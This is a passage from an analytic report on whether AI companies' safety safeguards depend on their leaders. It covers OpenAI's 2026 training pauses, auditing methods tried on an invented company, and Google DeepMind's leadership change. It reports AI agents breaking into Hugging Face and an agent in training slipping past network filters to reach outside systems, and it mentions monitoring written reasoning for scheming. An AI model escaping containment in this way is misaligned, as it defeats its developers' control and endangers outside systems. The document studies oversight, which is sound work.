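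The April 2025 change moved authority from a person to a committee. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the Safety Advisory Group, and its leaders were to serve one-year terms in rotation. OpenAI said this would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation spreads knowledge, and losing one head no longer leaves the work without an owner. But a leader with a one-year term has little time to build the standing to oppose a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also still gave the group only an advisory role.

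Obsolete also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI disputed that description and said its practices were still rigorous. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard, even from inside, to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept the promise.

In February 2026 OpenAI returned to having a single head of preparedness when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Altman said the appointment would help him sleep better. His appointments and reorganisations could strengthen or weaken the safety staff, and no board member is publicly known to have opposed him on any of them after 2023.

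### The pauses of August and September 2026

The pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 are the best evidence that its safeguards can significantly disrupt its work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time and decided which could safely resume.

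Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework, in a coming model called Astra. OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until suitable safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

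A month later a second failure led to a broader stop. On 20 September an agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

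| What stopped | Was there a published rule beforehand? | What OpenAI required before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| July: advanced models running code or using internet tools in research systems | None that clearly required it | A review of each job |
| August: work on Astra below the new security standard | Yes, the Preparedness Framework | Moving the job to a more secure system |
| August: two weeks of reinforcement learning | Unclear | Stronger systems and wider monitoring |
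| September: the run whose agent got out | Partly, in procedures announced in August | A fix for the gap |
| September: all other training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | None that clearly required it | Proof that the fix worked, and more attempts to break it |

The slowdown on Astra looks most like the result of a rule. OpenAI had written years earlier that reaching the critical level would trigger extra precautions during development, and it applied them to a valuable model before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, read this as the framework working, but asked whether it would hold up under commercial pressure. The rule still left much to OpenAI's judgement, because it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after the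 warning.

The training pause is harder to attribute to the framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the critical level. But if the two weeks were over when OpenAI described them on 18 August, they began by 4 August, at least three days before it provisionally rated Astra critical. The rating therefore probably did not prompt the pause, though early test results may have. OpenAI said it paused to take time to meet its own standards, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

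The case for an executive decision is stronger for September. OpenAI had procedures for stopping a suspicious run, but no published procedure required it to stop everything else. Eight days after the agent got out, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document safety before continuing any such run, and that it was still working on a framework to codify this.

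Altman, as chief executive, had the authority to order both pauses and to end them. OpenAI has not said who made either decision, and its August account mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the foundation's safety committee. That committee can halt a release, but its published powers are less clear on stopping research inside the company. In September OpenAI promised to resume only when "we are confident" in additional safeguards, as quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI therefore judged when it was safe to train models that it wanted to train.

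OpenAI later said the pause had ended on 1 October. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company does seem to have done real work to meet its conditions for restarting. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that agents OpenAI had set to attack its own systems found flaws in nearly all the services that still had some connection to the internet. But outsiders had no say in whether the repairs were good enough, and apparently learned of the restart three weeks after it happened.

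None of this tested what would have happened if Altman had wanted to carry on, because he was already leaning towards caution. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, he raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He was also under pressure from lawmakers, former employees and the publicity over Hugging Face. The pauses were expensive, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring alone would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The pauses are good evidence that the company's leaders would accept some delay for safety in 2026, but only weak evidence that anyone could have imposed it on them.

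One of the new procedures does move power away from the top. When monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An engineer who stops a run under this procedure is following instructions and does not need to persuade Altman first. The order to stop also has to work in practice, and OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November the company had a central system that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

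Altman could still withdraw these instructions, and the teams work for him. The proposal to require safety documents before each run could go further, because training could not proceed until someone accepted the evidence that it was safe, whereas in September it would have continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI has not yet decided whether the person who accepts the evidence could be someone Altman cannot replace.

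## How to test whether a safeguard depends on the leader

An outsider can judge whether a safety rule constrains a company only from cases in which the chief executive wants something that conflicts with the rule. When the chief executive already wants what the rule requires, the company might comply even without it.

Larkfield, an invented company, has a rule that no new AI model reaches the public until a panel of five outside experts has finished a safety review. In four years it has made 30 releases and reported no breach of the rule.

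A record of compliant releases is evidence that a review rule is leader-independent only if the rule sometimes clashed with what the chief executive wanted. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that the rule is leader-independent, and that a leader-independent rule would hold in 90% of clashes and a leader-dependent one in 30%, since even a weak rule may hold when the chief executive doesn't care much about the release. If the chief executive wanted the review anyway, a compliant release is equally likely in both cases, so 30 such releases don't change the odds. A single clash in which the rule holds moves the odds to three to one in favour of leader-independence (0.9 ÷ 0.3), and a single clash in which it fails moves them to seven to one against (0.7 ÷ 0.1). Auditors therefore have to find past clashes, stage new ones safely, or work out how a clash would probably end.

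### Tracing authority

The cheapest method is to establish on paper who could weaken the safeguard:

1. List everyone who can amend the rule, waive it, cut its funding or reassign the people who apply it.
2. Find out who appoints each of them, sets their pay and can dismiss them.
3. Do the same for the appointers, until each chain ends either at the chief executive or at someone the chief executive can neither choose nor remove.

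| Power over Larkfield's review | Who holds it | Who chooses them | Can the chief executive use it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the rule | Five of the seven directors | Shareholders | No |
| Waive it for one release | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Cut the panel's budget | A committee of outside directors | The board | No |
| Replace panel members | The rest of the panel | The panel itself | No |

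Larkfield scores four out of four, which is better than any of the AI companies' real frameworks would do.

Outsiders often can't get the documents this method needs, such as the secret agreement behind Anthropic's trust. The method also covers only formal powers. OpenAI's directors had undisputed authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, so an auditor tracing that authority days before they gave way would have rated the board's control highly. British law makes a similar distinction. A company accused of a core health and safety offence can argue that it could not reasonably have done more, and the law firm Burges Salmon points out that this defence depends on "the reality of safety", not its appearance.

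### The record of conflict

An auditor can collect the decisions in which the safeguard conflicted with what the leader wanted and count how often it was followed. This requires evidence of what the leader wanted before each decision, such as launch plans, budgets and emails. Larkfield's planned launch dates are useful because managers set them before anyone knew how long the review would take.

The panel finished before the planned date in 24 of the 30 releases. The test excludes these releases because waiting for the panel did not delay them. In the other six, the panel needed more time and the chief executive told colleagues that she wanted to keep the date.

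| Extra time the panel needed | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 days | Larkfield waited |
| 9 days | Larkfield waited |
| 3 weeks | Larkfield called the model an update to an older one and launched on time |
| 4 weeks | Larkfield launched on time, calling the model a "research preview" |
| 5 weeks | Larkfield launched another "research preview" on time |
| 7 weeks | The panel dropped half its tests at the chief executive's request and finished on time |

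The review held in two cases out of six. Larkfield could still report no breach, because the rule covers only "new models" and the head of product, who works for the chief executive, decides what counts as one. In the last case the panel finished a review, but a much smaller one. Nobody amended the rule, waived it, cut the panel's budget or replaced its members. The auditor's list left out the power to decide when the rule applies. NASA's fuel tank team used the same power when it recorded its certification gaps under another name. With that power added to the list, Larkfield scores four out of five for authority, but the company got around those four by using the fifth.

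Using the odds above, the two successes multiply the auditor's odds that the rule is leader-independent by nine, and the four failures divide them by 2,401, leaving a chance of less than half of one per cent. The three relabelled launches all used the same gap, so an auditor might fairly treat them as one failure, which raises the chance to about 16%. The record also shows roughly how long a delay makes the rule fail, since the rule held when waiting took nine days or less and failed when it took three weeks or more.

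A record with few conflicts between a leader and a safeguard is hard to interpret. A chief executive may never have challenged a rule because it was so strong that they expected to lose, or because they agreed with it. An auditor also has to leave out sacrifices that the leader made willingly. Griffin's decision to launch the shuttle in 2006 over his safety chief's objection counts as a conflict, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't, because nothing suggests that Altman opposed them.

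### Absences and exercises

American bank regulators have long advised banks to keep staff in sensitive posts away from work for two consecutive weeks a year, because many frauds come to light when somebody else does the job. A chief executive's absence can provide a similar test if deputies make decisions without consulting the boss. While Larkfield's chief executive was on leave for six weeks, her deputy made two releases, but both reviews finished early, so the auditor learned nothing from them. Even if a review had run late and the deputy had waited, he might only have been doing what he thought she would want, or avoiding blame until she returned. An absence shows whether a safeguard needs the leader's attention, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the safeguard would survive the leader's opposition.

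To create the missing conflict, the leader can ask staff for an improper waiver as an exercise, while the auditor records who refuses. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a caller posing as a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. Yet 21 of the nurses set out to give the drug, actually a harmless pill, before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a version with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues, and 16 of 18 did not go through with the order. Staff seem much more willing to refuse when they know the danger and can consult somebody.

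At Larkfield, the board's chair persuades the chief executive to telephone all ten managers who can release a model to the public. The chief executive makes the calls in one afternoon so that word does not spread, and asks each manager to release the next model before the panel has finished, "just this once". Four refuse and six agree. The chair explains the exercise to each manager straight after the call, before anyone can launch anything, and nobody is penalised.

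The result could mislead in either direction. Some managers may have guessed that it was a test, in which case refusing took no courage. Others may have agreed because they trusted this chief executive to have a good reason, and would have refused a successor they distrusted. A company can't run the exercise often, because staff will start to suspect that real emergencies are tests. The companies that most need the exercise are also the least likely to run it, because it requires the leader's cooperation.

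### Interviews and surveys

Asking people what they would do is easier than testing them, but their answers may be too optimistic. When Hofling's team described the telephone call to 12 other nurses, ten said they would not give the drug. An auditor will therefore probably learn more by asking employees what they expect to happen in their company, or what they have already seen, than by asking what they would do themselves.

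Most safety-climate surveys cover conditions under the current leader. A pair of questions can distinguish confidence in the safeguard from confidence in the leader. At Larkfield, 86% of employees agree that the panel will finish its review before the next launch, but only 38% think it would do so if a new chief executive wanted to skip the review. The 48-point gap roughly measures how much of the staff's confidence depends on the current leader. Employees' expectations could be wrong, especially if they have never worked on a launch.

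Interviews can reveal how a safeguard would fail. Several of Larkfield's launch managers tell the auditor, in confidence, that everyone knows about the "research preview" label. The auditor should interview the people who would have to stop a launch as well as the managers who describe the system. In its first briefings, NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board's investigation found otherwise.

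Employees may also censor themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons: staff may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, have pay that depends on the company's success, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The paper recommends anonymous reporting, private interviews and a clear explanation of what staff may legally say.

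Survey researchers also use a technique called randomised response for sensitive questions. The auditor asks 200 employees whether they have ever helped to relabel a model to avoid a review. Each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't incriminate anyone. If 65% say yes, about 50 points of that come from the coin, and the remaining 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise, and with 200 employees the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%.

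| Method | What the auditor counted | Larkfield's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing authority | Powers that the chief executive cannot use alone | 4 of 5 |
| Record of conflict | Late reviews that delayed the launch in full | 2 of 6 |
| Exercise | Managers who refused an improper request | 4 of 10 |
| Survey | Employees who expect the review to survive an opposed leader | 38% |

Averaging these scores would be a mistake, because a chief executive who wants to launch needs only one way around the review. The conflict record should count most, since it is the only one of the four based on real launches the chief executive wanted to keep on schedule.

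### Treating the chief executive as a hazard

At airlines, management of change covers new managers as well as new aircraft and mergers. Baron (2019), in *The CEO as a Top-Level Hazard*, applies it to a new chief executive who is known for neglecting safety. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, published the article in its magazine as the author's opinion. An airline's safety manager would go through these steps:

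1. State the hazard, which is that the chief executive has a history of putting profit ahead of safety.
2. List what might follow, such as poor maintenance, suppressed safety information, tired crews and high staff turnover.
3. Rate each risk by its likelihood and its consequences.
4. Reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, or remove the hazard.

The last step is difficult because serious risks need management's approval and the remedies cost money, so the safety manager may need the chief executive's permission to address a risk the chief executive poses. Baron sees three options: do nothing, educate the chief executive, or get the board to dismiss them. He prefers education but admits that it won't work on someone who refuses to listen. He adds that airline boards very rarely dismiss a chief executive over safety, and that in some companies nobody has the legal power to do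 it.

A board could avoid most of this problem by doing the assessment itself before offering anyone the job. If Larkfield's board assessed its safeguards as well as the candidate, it would see that letting the head of product decide what counts as a "new model" makes the review vulnerable. It could then give that power to the panel while the current chief executive is still willing to agree.

Baron would use the same process for a chief executive already in office. Repeating it annually would cover a sitting leader's change of mind, which British regulators' rules on reorganisation largely don't cover. But the method depends on predictions, and only a comparison before and after the succession can check them. Directors will also be reluctant to write down that a candidate they have just chosen is a hazard.

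### Modelling how an authority decays

Some safeguards weaken without any single decision that an auditor could count. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues note in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* that such drift is obvious in retrospect but hard to see from inside. It wore away NASA's reforms after the Challenger accident. When NASA under O'Keefe set up its independent technical authority, a scheme of expert warrants, it asked Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse how the authority might fail.

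*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes how researchers started with the hazard the authority was meant to control, poor decisions by engineers and managers leading to an accident. They then mapped who was responsible for what and looked for four types of failure: the authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect on the spacecraft. This produced a list of about 250 risks.

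To find out which risks mattered most, they used system dynamics, a way of simulating how quantities such as workload, experience and credibility affect each other over time. The simulation depends on feedback loops. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, while a reinforcing loop makes it larger. Four loops explain most of the results:

| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Pushing the limit | Successful launches raise expectations, which increase the pressure to launch more often |
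| Complacency | When engineers fix problems, safety looks like a solved problem, so managers move money elsewhere and risk rises unnoticed |
| Investigation bottleneck | Experts with too many incidents to investigate cut corners, so faults remain and cause more incidents |
| Prestige | A respected authority attracts the best engineers, whose good decisions earn it more respect; when respect falls, the loop runs backwards |

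The investigation bottleneck starts as a balancing loop because experts first respond to extra incidents by working faster. It becomes a reinforcing loop when they run out of time. If Larkfield's panel can properly review four models a month and the company sends it six, the panel may cope for a while by rushing. But if rushed reviews miss faults that the panel later has to investigate, the next month's workload will be even heavier.

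The group ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the authority's settings by up to 30% in either direction. The authority succeeded in more than 75% of the runs. Its effectiveness rose quickly, slipped a little as people became complacent, then settled at a level that kept risk low for decades. In the other runs, its effectiveness rose and then collapsed, typically because the authority lacked money, staff or support. Accidents followed, and NASA put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use them well. Its overworked experts began issuing large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

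The most useful finding from the simulation is that the number of problems under investigation gives an earlier warning than the number of waivers, which grew only once risk was already climbing fast. Dulac and colleagues also suggest watching whether the authority can still recruit the most respected engineers, because employees know which jobs carry prestige. An auditor at Larkfield could track who applies to join the panel and who turns it down.

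The group also found that NASA had protected the warrant holders from budget and schedule pressure, but not the engineers who helped them. These "trusted agents" also worked on the projects they were helping to check, so the information they gave the warrant holders was less independent than the warrant holders themselves. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), a later report by the same laboratory, suggests having an outsider enforce safety standards so that a shrinking budget or a tight schedule can't weaken the safety programme.

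The 75% success rate depends on the researchers' starting values and their choice of 30%, so it isn't a forecast. A hostile leader could cut a team's budget by much more than that. The researchers built the model from accident reports, books, interviews and Leveson's long experience of NASA, so it is best read as a careful statement of expert opinion. Its main variables include management's perception of success but not the arrival of a new Administrator. Griffin replaced the warrants about a year later, too soon for either of the simulated futures to play out. The method is good at showing how a safeguard might weaken under steady pressure, but much less good at showing whether one person could abolish it.

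### Counting experts and reading speeches

To estimate a software project's truck factor, the algorithm in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* uses the project's history of changes:

1. It gives each developer a score for each file. The score is higher if the developer created the file, rises with each change they make and falls as other people change it.
2. It counts developers with high enough scores as the file's authors.
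3. It removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and so on.
4. It stops when more than half of the files have no author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

If one engineer wrote 40 of the 100 files in Larkfield's testing software and a second wrote 25, losing both would leave more than half the files without an author, so the truck factor is two. Larkfield should train more people. But the truck factor would still be two if both engineers thought safety reviews were a waste of time, because a file's history doesn't show what its author would refuse to do.

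An auditor could apply the same idea to past disputes, by removing people from those instead of from the code. Both times Larkfield waited, the head of the panel had personally refused the chief executive's request to hurry. Without her, the review might have failed in all six cases, though another member could have stepped in. Larkfield's safeguard may therefore depend on both a chief executive who rarely pushes to cut long delays and a panel head who sometimes refuses.

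Outsiders who cannot see these records can still read what leaders say. In *Using “CEO-speak” to prioritize a safety culture*, Craig and Amernic (2023) studied the language of the chief executive of the American railway Norfolk Southern, mainly in the year before one of its trains derailed and spilled toxic chemicals at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. They recommend that chief executives use the word "safety", avoid platitudes about it, show genuine commitment, cite meaningful measures and acknowledge the risks of their operations.

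This is sensible advice for a speechwriter but a poor test, because any company can hire someone to write a letter with all five features. Craig and Amernic also chose a railway that had just had a disaster. To show that language predicts accidents, a researcher would have to rate letters from many railways without knowing which of them later had one. Tony Hayward's "laser" promise at BP sounded committed too. Language is more useful as a prompt for other checks. If a chief executive who has always described specific safety targets stops doing so, an auditor has a reason to look at the next budget.

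### What outside reviewers of AI companies examine

Several proposals would let outsiders check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks, but they mostly deal with present conduct. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company is following its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough. A safeguard that depends on the leader could pass both kinds of review as long as the leader supports it.

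The result also depends on how deeply the reviewers look. In the paper's minimal option, one of the big accounting firms reads organisation charts and public documents. At Larkfield, that firm would find the rule, the panel and no breaches. In the most thorough option, AI experts join the accountants every 12 months to interview staff and inspect internal and technical records. The company also delays certain activities until it complies in key areas. These reviewers would probably discover the "research previews", but they might still conclude that Larkfield had complied, because the framework lets the head of product decide what counts as a new model. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments can become box-ticking, and recommend replacing optional wording with specific conditions.

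The same paper discusses reviews triggered by an event instead of held on a fixed schedule. A change of chief executive would be an obvious event to add. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 had already promised outside compliance reviews when the paper was published.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of leadership. It proposes that auditors examine whole companies, including how they make safety decisions, with access to governance records and staff. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. An auditor could list "the present chief executive remains in office and supports the review" as an assumption, and the finding would then lapse on the day a new chief executive took over. But the paper's four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems,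 information security and social harms such as addiction, so auditors would not examine a change of leader as a risk in its own right. The industry's own guidance is narrower, as a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that represents leading AI companies, covers outside assessments of safety claims but not broader auditing.

Outside audits are about to begin on a larger scale. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have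 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

For now, these audits also depend on leaders, because the companies' leaders signed the agreement voluntarily and their successors could withdraw from it. State law offers firmer support in Illinois. It now requires developers of the most advanced models to commission an independent audit every year and sets rules for accessing and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has created a register of AI auditors and ordered work on standards for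 them, and Virginia is studying whether to license them. A chief executive covered by the Illinois law can't simply cancel the audit, though the company still writes the safety framework that the law requires it to follow.

Whoever sets the standards for these auditors could add a test of dependence on the leader with little extra work. A company already has the dates of its planned launches, the dates its safety reviews ended and a list of the releases it exempted. An auditor who can see all three has most of what they need to compile a record of conflict.

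## What a new leader's different stance reveals

A succession can create a conflict between a leader and a safeguard, which an auditor would otherwise have to find in old records or stage as an exercise. If a new chief executive cares less about a safeguard than the old one did, outsiders can watch whether it survives. The conclusions they can draw depend on both what happens to the safeguard and how the successor views the old stance.

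### Four cases

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, each has a safety review, which is leader-dependent in 100 of them and leader-independent in the other 100. Every company then appoints a chief executive who, unlike the previous one, wants the review gone. Over the next three years, 60 of the leader-dependent reviews lapse. Ten of the leader-independent reviews also lapse, for reasons unrelated to the new leader's wishes, such as a merger.

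Of the 70 reviews that lapsed, 60 were leader-dependent, or about 86%. Of the 130 that survived, 40 were leader-dependent, or about 31%. Bayes' rule gives the same answers in general form:

new odds of dependence = old odds × (chance of the event if dependent ÷ chance of the event if not)

After a lapse, the odds are 1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.1), or six to one, which is a probability of 86%. After persistence, they are 1 × (0.4 ÷ 0.9), or four to nine, which is a probability of 31%.

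The result is very different if all the new chief executives agree with the old stance. Suppose 85 of the leader-dependent reviews then survive, along with 90 of the others. A surviving review is 49% likely to be leader-dependent, down from 50% initially. A review that lapses is only 60% likely to be leader-dependent (15 out of 25), because a review that lapses under a leader who agrees with the old stance has probably lapsed for a reason other than the leader's stance.

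| Successor's view of the old stance | Chance of dependence if the safeguard persists | Chance of dependence if it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 31% | 86% |
| Agrees | 49% | 60% |
| Unknown, with a 40% chance of disagreement | 43% | 77% |

NASA's expert warrants lapsed under an Administrator who disagreed with his predecessor about how to organise them, so they belong in the top right of the table. Alcoa's safety programme persisted under O'Neill's deputy, which is almost no evidence that it would survive a leader who disagreed with him. At BP, Hayward promised to be stricter than Browne, so the change of leader did not test whether safeguards would survive someone less cautious.

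The last row uses the same 40% chance of disagreement as the model in the first section. On these assumptions, a lapse raises the chance that the successor disagrees from 40% to 65%, which leaves about a one in three chance that the successor supported the safeguard and lost it anyway. Outsiders who do not know a successor's views would count the lapse twice if they treated it as proof of disagreement and then read the answer from the top row.

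Boards also tend to change leaders when a company is in trouble, and trouble threatens safeguards under any leader. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of a lapse to 70% for safeguards that depend on the leader and 40% for those that don't. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, a lapse makes dependence only 64% likely, even if the new leader openly opposed the safeguards.

Auditors can learn little from a safeguard's survival until long after the new leader arrives. If lapses under an opposed successor are equally likely at any time in the three years, only about 10% of leader-dependent safeguards and 1% of the others will have lapsed after four months. A safeguard still operating then is 48% likely to be leader-dependent, so its survival has barely changed the auditor's estimate.

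### The handover at Google DeepMind

By early December 2026, Google DeepMind had also been under new management for four months. On 5 August, Google announced that Demis Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control. He became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its operations as a senior vice president. He reports to Sundar Pichai and is responsible for Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

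Pichai and Hassabis did not mention safety in the notes they sent to staff that day. Hassabis came closest when he wrote that it was critical to "get the next steps right" so that AI goes well for humanity. He said he would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, but neither note named anyone to take over his part in safety decisions.

An announcement about new jobs might leave out safety because nothing about it was changing, or because nobody had thought about it. Either way, an employee who would once have taken a worry about a launch to Hassabis cannot tell from the notes who now has the final say below Pichai, and outsiders do not know whose decisions to compare with Hassabis's.

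Kavukcuoglu wrote in his own memo that "our mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He also called delivering the Gemini roadmap his primary focus and said DeepMind had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Almost any head of an AI company would write the first statement, and the others describe the job Pichai had just given him. He did not say in the memo what he would give up for safety. A decision that set Google back, such as holding back a finished model because its tests were incomplete, would be much better evidence. Until there is evidence of that kind, DeepMind belongs in the last row of the table.

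### The AI responsibility team

Three weeks after the handover, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which runs lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary of her report, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*.

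Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September, as part of a wider reorganisation, and reports another worry that the team would be less able to identify cybersecurity threats in new models. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better shape safety across its models and products.

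The worry about access is understandable, because a tester who works beside the engineers hears early what a new model can do and can ask for an extra test before anyone has set a launch date. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous summary and so a weak source, reports that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. Those resources would let the team run tests but would not help it work out which tests a new model needs.

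Independence is harder to judge, because the team has moved from one interested party to another. The testers no longer work for the executive who has to deliver Gemini, and Kavukcuoglu presumably can no longer cut the team or replace its head on his own. In that narrow sense, the team depends less on DeepMind's leader than it did in July. But it now belongs to the lobbyists, who have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe and so have their own reasons to dislike a bad test result. That arrangement is far from what the Columbia investigators recommended for NASA, which was a separate body with its own money.

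Pichai had argued for nearly the opposite arrangement in April 2024. He announced in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, that Responsible AI teams from Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He had recently moved other responsibility teams into Google's central Trust and Safety group, so the policy was never to gather everyone at DeepMind. The team that left in 2026 may include few of the people who arrived in 2024. Even so, Google's main aim in placing safety staff changed from keeping them close to the models to keeping them close to one another.

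The 2026 move had a precedent. In 2022, Google put an AI ethics team called RESIN into the compliance unit of global affairs, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an article from early 2024. Google said the aim was "more centralized governance", but some members feared that their work would shift from preventing harm to consumers towards protecting Google. Google later split RESIN up.

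Google reorganised its responsibility teams at least three times in the 55 months before Hassabis stepped back, counting that split and the April 2024 changes. At that rate, there is about a one in five chance of another reorganisation in any four-month period, whoever is running DeepMind. The timing of the 2026 move suggests a link to the change of leader, but a coincidence would not be very surprising.

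### What has stayed in place

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, runs to more than 90 pages and assesses the new model against DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and the manipulation of users, with a section on independent testing for each. It also covers loss of control and whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. Google found that Argon did not significantly speed up AI research from end to end, although parts of that research were becoming automated. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) is Google's shorter account for the general public.

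Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out nine months before the handover. At that time, the framework covered dangerous weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and took only an "exploratory approach" to the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Argon report still covers the first four subjects and fully assesses the fifth, so the safeguard has grown, at least in scope.

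A long report can describe rushed tests, so a report's scope does not measure the quality of the testing. Some of the testing may have taken place before the responsibility team moved, because Google was already training Gemini 4 in early August. The first model tested entirely after September will be a better guide to what the move changed.

A more capable model followed within weeks. On 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced it in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Thirteen days later, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, he announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The gap could have been a safety precaution, an ordinary commercial rollout or both. To learn about Kavukcuoglu's stance, an auditor would need to know which tests finished in those 13 days and whether a bad result could have delayed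 the release further.

| Safeguard | Before the handover | Since the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | In use since May 2024, with several revisions | Google applied it to Argon |
| Published safety reports | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
| Tests by outsiders | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by the UK's AI Security Institute among others | Argon, in all three areas of misuse |
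| Tests for help with weapons of mass destruction | A team inside DeepMind | Argon's report includes them, but the team is now in global affairs |
| Teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security | Inside DeepMind | Still inside DeepMind, according to Daily News |

Google's ban on using its AI for weapons is missing from the table because the company dropped it in February 2025, when Hassabis still ran DeepMind. The Pentagon contract also predates the handover, so both changes happened under Hassabis and can't be blamed on his successor.

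Safety researchers at DeepMind have also continued to take public positions. The DeepMind Institute, a site that Hassabis introduces with Shane Legg and James Manyika, publishes essays on the future of AI. In one, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must keep an AI model's written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. The essay does not bind Kavukcuoglu, but outsiders could cite it to criticise Google if the company later trained a model in a way that hid its reasoning.

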